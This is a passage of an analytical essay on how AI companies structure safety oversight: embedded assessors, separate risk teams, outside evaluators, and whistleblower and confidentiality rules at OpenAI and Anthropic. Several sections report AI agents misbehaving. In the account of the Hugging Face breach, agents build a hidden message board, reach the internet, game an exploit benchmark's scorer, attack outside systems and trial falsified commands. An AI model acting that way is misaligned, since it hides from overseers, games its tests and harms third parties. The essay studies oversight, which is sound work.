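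An embedded assessor can also act on a problem while there is time to fix it. Halfway through training, the team can change how it grades the model's answers, often without missing a deadline. If the team finds the same defect a week before launch, executives have to choose between delaying the release and shipping a model they know is flawed.

Timing also affects whether people speak up. The employee in the earlier example faced a $4 million threshold because the warning had only a one-in-twenty chance of success. If an early warning has an even chance because the fix is cheap, the threshold falls to $400,000. Embedding can therefore encourage candour without new protection from retaliation, as long as the fix stays cheap.

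OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument in 2026, when they merged the company's safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a July memo that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training models faster and releasing them more often. He told Zeff, who reported on the memo for *Wired*, that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, the company's president, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

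Supporters of embedding also doubt that central teams achieve much. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an article mostly critical of the company, concedes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. It adds that many security departments have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for this reason.

### What people close to the work noticed

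The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows both the value and the limits of being close to the work. During training in May, OpenAI's models began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that stored software packages, and then used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team noticed signs of both in late May. When the server crashed on 4 July, the leaders who responded did not know that the models had built a message board, so they treated the crash as an ordinary security fault. By 8 July the models had a new message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

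People at OpenAI had the crucial knowledge about five weeks before the outage. A separate risk team that relied on formal reports would probably not have learned of it any sooner. But the knowledge did not help, because it did not reach the people who decided whether to continue. Embedding safety staff in research teams helps a company notice problems, but the company still needs a way to tell someone who can stop the work.

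The argument that embedded staff can improve the model itself has better evidence. After the breach, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, and the newer Astra model never did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the improvement to several long-running projects, including more careful grading during training, and a team that only wrote reports could not have made those changes.

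But that work began well before the July merger, so it is weak evidence about who should manage safety staff. The company that trained Astra to resist temptation also designed the test of whether the training had worked, and a second team with no stake in the result would be useful there.

### Three years of reorganisations

OpenAI has broken up or merged several safety teams since 2024. Press accounts often list them together, but they did quite different jobs.

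The Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in 2023, researched how to keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its existing computing power and hoped to solve the problem within four years, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that disagreements with the leadership had reached a breaking point and called for a change of culture, according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024).

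The team never got the computing power it was promised. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts its share at 1% to 2%, a twentieth to a tenth of the pledge, on the company's oldest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his shares when he left the company, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained by that August. He thought people were "individually giving up".

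Supporters of embedding can argue from this episode that safety staff should work where managers allocate computing power, since a separate, named team with a public promise of computing power still struggled to get it. Opponents can point out that Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities, which a new reporting line doesn't change.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team advised on policies that would help the company and society at large (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a team it had described as working to keep its AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The company gave the members other jobs and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission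 alignment team*). Achiam resigned five months later.

The July 2026 merger went further, because it covered the staff who test models and build safeguards. Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety, and the safety teams began reporting to her. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

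Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. The merger also fits poorly with the arrangement EU regulators presume sufficient, in which the executive who monitors risks does not also run research. OpenAI could answer that its Safety Advisory Group does the monitoring, but that group has also had upheavals. In 2025 OpenAI told Obsolete that it had consolidated all safety governance under the group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. She left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

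### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

Preparedness came closest of these teams to being a risk team in the ordinary sense, but its leaders did not last long. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, to another research role in 2024. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team at the company. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026, and he held it for about five months.

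In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the report and said that Scandinaro's departure from the post was understood to be the only change. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story when TNW added OpenAI's denial to its own.

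The two accounts agree that Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness and now studies the implications of self-improving AI, and that different senior people are responsible for different dangers. They disagree about whether the team still exists as a unit.

The quality of risk assessments depends more on whether someone still combines the findings about different risks than on the name. A model that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at speeding up its own development may be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude alone. OpenAI says Jain is responsible for combining the findings, but he also runs the rest of the safety organisation. The company has not announced a new head of Preparedness.

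### The slowdown that followed

About a week after the reported change, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the finding about the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one major kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting for permission to resume.

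Weeks after merging the teams, the company announced that its next model might be too dangerous to develop as planned. This is good evidence against the claim that safety staff under a research executive can't slow anything down. The company probably wouldn't have made that announcement if it had merged the teams to silence safety staff.

The slowdown is weak evidence that the merger helped. OpenAI had published the framework that required it in 2023, long before the merger, and has not named the people who made the decision in August. The two-week pause was partly a response to the Hugging Face breach, which had already brought the company a great deal of bad publicity. The finding was also hard to dispute, since in later tests Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and chained them into a working attack.

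OpenAI may also have missed an earlier case. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts had argued, two weeks before the Astra announcement, that the models behind the breach might already have crossed the level at which the company's own rules required a pause. OpenAI implicitly disagrees, since it calls Astra the first model it has placed at that level. The new structure will face a harder test when a result is ambiguous, no scandal is in the news, and a launch is a week away.

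### Influence that depends on goodwill

Technology companies employed embedded ethics staff long before they had catastrophic risks to assess. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in the industry. Most had little formal authority. They had to win over product teams one at a time, and the managers of those teams were rewarded for launching products and hitting numerical targets, which ethics work rarely helps them do. Ethics workers could get a lot done if the product manager was sympathetic but very little otherwise, and they took a personal risk by pressing an unsympathetic manager.

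The same interviews showed that frequent reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on, a problem that bears directly on OpenAI. An embedded assessor's influence comes largely from such relationships, so a company that embeds its safety staff and then reshuffles them every few months loses much of the benefit.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) found much the same when they interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Companies often acted only after bad press or outside pressure, and their performance measures gave staff little reason to do the work. Both samples are small, and most participants worked on problems such as unfair treatment of users, where a mistake is easier to reverse. Neither study compared embedded staff with a separate team that had real power, so they don't show which would have done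 better.

Separate teams are easier to abolish. Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team elsewhere in the company in 2022 and dismissed the rest in 2023. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and its Responsible AI team a year later, and Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team soon after Elon Musk bought the company. An executive can close a department with one announcement, but removing thirty people from thirty projects takes longer. However, journalists noticed when these departments closed, whereas nobody outside the company would notice if thirty embedded assessors gradually spent more time on product work.

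The pace of releases may matter more than either arrangement. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay about it in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of its failures are growing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that he blames the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

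Chen and Robinson agree that the company was moving fast. Chen wanted to place safety staff closer to the builders so that safety staff could keep up, but Robinson thought the pace was too fast for anyone to be careful enough. If he is right, embedding helps safety staff adapt to a pace that they should be able to slow down.

### Letting someone else set their pay

Another example with invented numbers shows what a company gains and loses by embedding assessors in research teams. Suppose a model has 100 serious defects, of which 80 are easy to fix and 20 would delay the launch. A separate risk team notices 60% of each kind and reports them all, so the company hears about 48 easy fixes and 12 defects that would delay the launch. Embedded assessors notice 90% of each kind. They report all the easy fixes they see, but their boss is the research lead, and they keep quiet about anything that would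 delay the launch. The company hears about 72 easy fixes and none of the 20 defects that would delay the launch.

Embedding comes out ahead on a simple count, 72 to 60. The research lead can point to many repairs, and the assessors can truthfully say that colleagues listen to them, but the company has learned nothing about the 20 defects that should have made it stop.

A mixed design tries to keep the knowledge that assessors gain from working inside research teams without discouraging them from reporting problems. Assessors would work among the builders, but the head of a separate risk team would hire them, set their pay and decide their promotions. The research lead could comment on their work but not grade it. Every serious finding would go to the research lead and the head of risk at the same time, so that the lead could begin repairs but could not withhold the finding. The head of risk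 would also need control over dismissal, since a fair appraisal does not help an assessor who has already lost the job. Three OpenAI safety researchers lost their jobs in October 2026.

In the example, these assessors would notice 18 of the 20 costly defects. If they reported 12 of those, or two-thirds, they would match the separate team on the defects that matter most and still be far ahead on the rest. That seems achievable, but it isn't guaranteed. People find it hard to write damning reports about colleagues they have lunch with, and an assessor who hopes to become a researcher has a reason to please the research lead even if someone else signs the appraisal. A lead who dislikes an assessor can also stop inviting them to meetings. An assessor who owns shares gains from a successful launch no matter who sets their salary. Moving assessors to a new project every year or so would weaken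 the friendships, but it would also lose some of the knowledge that justified embedding them.

The design also depends on where the two management chains meet. At OpenAI the leaders for each kind of risk report to Jain, an arrangement that resembles the mixed design, but under the July arrangement Jain reported to Glaese, who was also responsible for research. If that is still so, an assessor's pay is independent of the research lead they work alongside but not of the executive who oversees research. A stricter version would keep the chains separate up to the chief executive, or give the head of risk a direct line to a board committee.

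OpenAI has tried another way to give staff inside research some power to block work. Since the Hugging Face breach, software has monitored the models' reasoning and actions during training and testing that involves tools. A severe alert now brings in the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, which safety staff could hardly have imposed without the researchers' agreement. In November 2026 OpenAI also announced Control Room, which it described as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

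The 30-minute rule is clever because doubt alone is enough to stop the run, so safety staff do not have to win an argument with the research lead. However, the researchers who want the run to continue help decide whether the alarm is false, and the rule covers training and testing but not the decision to launch. The rule also starts with an automated alert, so a researcher who only has a bad feeling about a model, like the team that noticed the odd notes in May, still has to persuade a manager to listen.

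## The case for outside assessors and the freedom to speak to them

A company can dismiss safety staff whether they work in a separate risk team or inside research. Supporters of outside assessment conclude that no employee is independent enough to have the last word on whether a model is safe. They want people the company can't dismiss to check the findings, and staff to be free to talk to those people. Assessors who can't talk to staff may not know which records to ask for.

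### The right to warn

The best-known case for this freedom is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published in June 2024. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, the signatories came together after Daniel Kokotajlo revealed that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

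The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not. They did not think that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough. But confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

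1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares and other financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
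4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories conceded that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, that companies could protect their trade secrets, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by Saunders, one of the signatories, defines trade secrets narrowly as information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. Confidential information is a much larger category, which includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. On these definitions, an employee could presumably reveal that managers had ignored a warning, but not how the company had trained the model.

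Evidence of a danger may be a trade secret. A model's written reasoning can show that it identified an action as forbidden and took it anyway, but that reasoning could also help competitors learn how to build a similar model. In 2026, OpenAI treated such text as intellectual property when it limited how much outside investigators could quote.

### Six days at OpenAI

Those investigators were looking into the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the main test so far of letting outsiders examine a company's internal records. OpenAI gave access to two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they saw.

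OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded what one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands itself) wrote and did. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

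The investigators found that the breach began with an attempt to cheat. OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass, and about 1,200 agents ended up on the message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject strings obtained that way, so about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the calculated strings would have passed.

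Agents also experimented with falsifying the record. At least 96 of the transcripts showed clear evidence of commands that were not what they appeared to be, though every case the investigators found was a small trial.

Fortune (2026) reports that the outside analysis was 91 pages long and that OpenAI's report, published the same day, was 37. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outsiders' work informed the company's analysis.

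There was a lot the investigators could not check. They couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems for it. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, do much of the analysis. They did not catch Sol lying about what it read, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

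The scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on was a more serious limit. It covered seven questions about the agents, their instructions and the test. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, and the earlier message boards that OpenAI's staff had noticed in May. The investigators therefore could not explain why nobody who would stop the tests learned what the staff knew, which is what a company's directors or a regulator would most want to know.

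METR had asked for more than this. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model or analyse its training data.

### Agreeing with a weak argument

Jurkovic and colleagues had much less access for METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good aims.

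They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, readers can learn little from the report's reassuring conclusion, because Anthropic might well have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

Their main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve. Two limitations Anthropic lists for its own assessment are that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

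The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because people can learn how to evade a monitor from examples of it failing. But withholding them made the company look safer to the public than to people who had read everything, and even a careful member of the public could not correct for this without the reviewers.

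In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR far more access that autumn. This is only one company and one assessor, but it is evidence against the suspicion that assessors who criticise a company will always lose access.

### What the companies promised in September

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a release, when a company gave assessors access to a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. The main model in that breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants assessors to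 work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside assessors continuing, employee-like access and called on its competitors to follow. The assessors would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed up to a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside assessors.

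GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, offers a standard for judging the results. It recommends that assessments run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and whether the models have the aims their developers intended. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and have a clear way to escalate urgent findings.

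Anthropic has gone further towards this, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. But in its first long assessment, METR faced limits on testing and publication that few employees work under.

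OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against the company and whether it would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

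Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

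The restrictions on conversation weaken the case for outside assessment the most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. In the earlier condition for speaking up, the first rule raises *q*, the chance of punishment, because OpenAI finds out who wants to talk, and the second lowers *p*, the chance that talking changes anything. Staff already have reason to be careful, since OpenAI has dismissed its own contact person for METR. The Right to Warn letter called for nearly the opposite arrangement, an anonymous route to an independent organisation.

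OpenAI's rule on confirmation is easier to defend than its rule on contact. It keeps office rumours out of a published report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. These two terms give Apollo some protection in a dispute with OpenAI.

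### Access that the company can take back

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared outside assessors to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Gyges also objects that the two organisations are socially close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Many such ties would count as conflicts of interest under the rules for financial auditors. But few people understand these models well enough to assess them, and most of those people know one another, so a stricter rule might leave only assessors who are not very good at the work.

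Money is less of a threat to METR's independence because it charges nothing for these assessments and secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, which is small compared with those commitments. A firm that depended on assessment fees would have more to lose by offending a client.

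The need for future access is harder to avoid. In a footnote to their report on the breach, Wijk and colleagues admit they were "consciously aware" that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. This is a chilling effect on people OpenAI does not employ, and it required no threat from OpenAI. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing it.

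Companies can also steer an assessment by choosing what it covers. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation of the breach. METR's first assessment under the November agreement covers a single training run, so even an honest assessor could miss a problem in another run.

Even assessors with little power can lead a company to examine itself more closely. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and announced three in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), while gathering material for METR in August, the company's own staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

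Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies is premature while the methods are so unsettled. She wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. If an outside assessor reads secret evidence and publishes only a verdict, the public must take the assessor's judgment on trust. That is better than trusting the company alone, but it does little to settle how to measure the risk.

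### Assessors whom the company does not choose

A government could remove much of the assessors' dependence on the companies they assess by choosing the assessors itself and giving them a legal right of entry. All the companies could pay into a common fund, so that no assessor relied on one client. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a similar arrangement.

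| | Company invites the assessor | Regulator assigns the assessor, industry fund pays | Government staff work inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The company | The regulator | The government |
| Who can end access | The company | The regulator | The government |
| Who decides what to examine | The company and the assessor | The regulator | The government |
| Main weakness | Fear of losing the next invitation | Too few qualified assessors | Political pressure and loss of expert staff to the industry |

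The power to choose what to examine may matter as much as the power to choose the assessor. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, managers who suppressed half of all flags left 870 clean reports, 12.6% of which were for models with a hazard. If a regulator's assessors picked a fifth of the clean reports at random and checked them against the raw results, they would find every suppressed flag in that fifth. A clean report that passed the check would have only a 2.7% chance of being for a model with a hazard, the same as if the risk team had been honest.

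The threat of a random check also protects reports that nobody checks. Managers who suppress five flags would have a 67% chance of being caught at least once. If the company chooses which models the assessors see, it can suppress all five with no risk of being caught.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Requiring approval puts a regulator in a strong position to demand evidence, but approval comes too late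 for dangers that arise during development.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to what supporters of outside assessment want. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model during training and would not need to worry about being invited back. Companies are also trying to shape the rules. Anthropic drafted a variation on the FRONTIER Act, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Anthropic's draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

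Giving assessors a right of entry would not by itself free staff to talk to them. An employee who fears dismissal will be as guarded with a government evaluator as with METR, unless the law also protects their conversation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, companies would keep choosing most of their own assessors until the middle of 2028.

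## The case for strict company control of sensitive information

Some of what employees know would be dangerous if it leaked, although outside assessors learn more when employees can speak freely. A researcher who tests a model for biological dangers may write down which questions got past its safeguards and where its answers would have helped a novice most. Until the company fixes these weaknesses, the notes also show how to exploit them. Safety staff often know how the company trained the model, because they need that information to explain its odd behaviour. Those training details would also be useful to competitors.

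Employers who want strict control point out that a company can't undo a leak. They also argue that an individual employee is badly placed to judge what is harmless. A date, a chip count and a remark about a training method may each seem trivial, but a rival who already has two of them can learn a lot from the third.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and took no information about customers or partners. The breach supports employers' claim that routine discussions of work need protection. But no employee had disclosed the information, so better security would have helped more than stricter rules for staff.

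Leaks can also damage safety work. In September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make such models harder to monitor. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed weeks later deny being the source. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on designs that people can't monitor. They did not explain how, but a company that thinks a rival has already adopted such a design has less reason to avoid using one itself.

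### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, argued for confidentiality in a June 2024 reply to the Right to Warn letter. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) quotes the reply at length. Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist, but he objected to the letter's fourth principle, on publishing confidential information as a last resort. He thought this would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", and that a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough.

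Achiam's description was unfair to the system the signatories ultimately wanted, in which staff would try an anonymous process first. It was more accurate for the period before companies built that process, when each employee would decide alone what the public needed to know. Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, replied that the threat of disclosure was meant to make companies build it. OpenAI answered that it already had suitable routes. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee.

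Achiam's other argument was about trust between colleagues. For years, he wrote, people at AI companies had talked openly about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their leaders had supported this on the single condition that nobody shared confidential information. If safety staff broke that condition, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, which would hurt embedded assessors most.

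Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She wrote that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they did not want to release something with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that product staff can accept working with someone who may object, but weaker evidence that they would be as comfortable with someone who might publish what they said.

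Achiam's argument is much stronger against disclosure than against internal dissent. He conflated the two by imagining a safety worker who threatens either to "scuttle your launch" or to criticise it afterwards. Stopping a launch from inside reveals no secrets, and a company that treats the threat to do so as a betrayal has little use for safety staff.

Mowshowitz also thought the fourth principle went too far, partly because no promise to tolerate leaks would be credible. He thought people who saw a serious enough danger should break confidentiality and accept the consequences, though companies should not sue or blacklist them. Those consequences would deter frivolous leaks, but also people who were right and could not afford to lose their jobs.

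OpenAI cited trust again when it dismissed the three researchers in October 2026. Its first statement accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company later said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust", but gave no specifics (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

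A manager who no longer trusts an employee with secrets after a leak can hardly leave them in a job that involves secrets, even if the leak did no harm. However, nobody outside the company can check a loss of trust. A manager may also lose trust in an employee who keeps writing unwelcome reports, and may describe both cases in the same words.

### A promise never to criticise

OpenAI's exit agreements are the best evidence that an AI company has taken control too far. In addition to a confidentiality agreement, which covers what people learned at work, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that covered even criticism based on public information. The non-disparagement agreement protected the company's reputation, and none of the security arguments apply to it.

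SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that staff who criticised the company or refused the clause could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo understood from the paperwork and his messages with OpenAI that he had 60 days to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the shares, and he told the company he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

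According to Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, OpenAI's contracts for new staff also said that employees could lose vested equity if the company dismissed them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. An employee accused of leaking could therefore lose their savings as well as their job. Hilton credited OpenAI for withdrawing this clause.

OpenAI reversed its policy on exit agreements within days of the first press reports in May 2024, but the releases it gave former staff varied and were sometimes unclear. Its email to some of them, including Saunders, stated only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. OpenAI properly released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from his promise not to criticise the company but not from his promise to keep the agreement secret, so he had to ask for permission to tell anyone about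 the release. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, noted that under her agreement both parties had to sign any change, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

The reversal seems to have reached almost everyone. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed the agreements, knew of no one who signed after 2019 and didn't receive an email, except people whose agreements bound both sides. People who left earlier could get a release by asking.

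Dropping non-disparagement agreements may have changed less than the publicity suggested. Barnes wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism. A company can enforce its rules more strictly against a critic, lose interest in working with them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. If her experience is typical, a company could abolish every non-disparagement agreement and still hear very little criticism.

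Much less is public about the terms that departing staff sign today. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses against safety concerns, but this doesn't rule out clauses about other subjects. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not take away vested shares or use them to make people sign restrictive agreements.

But OpenAI had other ways to make former staff nervous. Its documents at the time let it buy back a former employee's holding at "fair market value" whenever it chose. In at least two share sales, it had capped sales at $2 million for each former employee and $10 million for each current one. OpenAI said it did not expect to change its newer policy of offering everyone the same terms, though this was not a promise to keep it.

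### Why vague rules matter most

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak and colleagues reply that the company was still developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI did not directly answer when a reporter asked which policies the researchers had broken.

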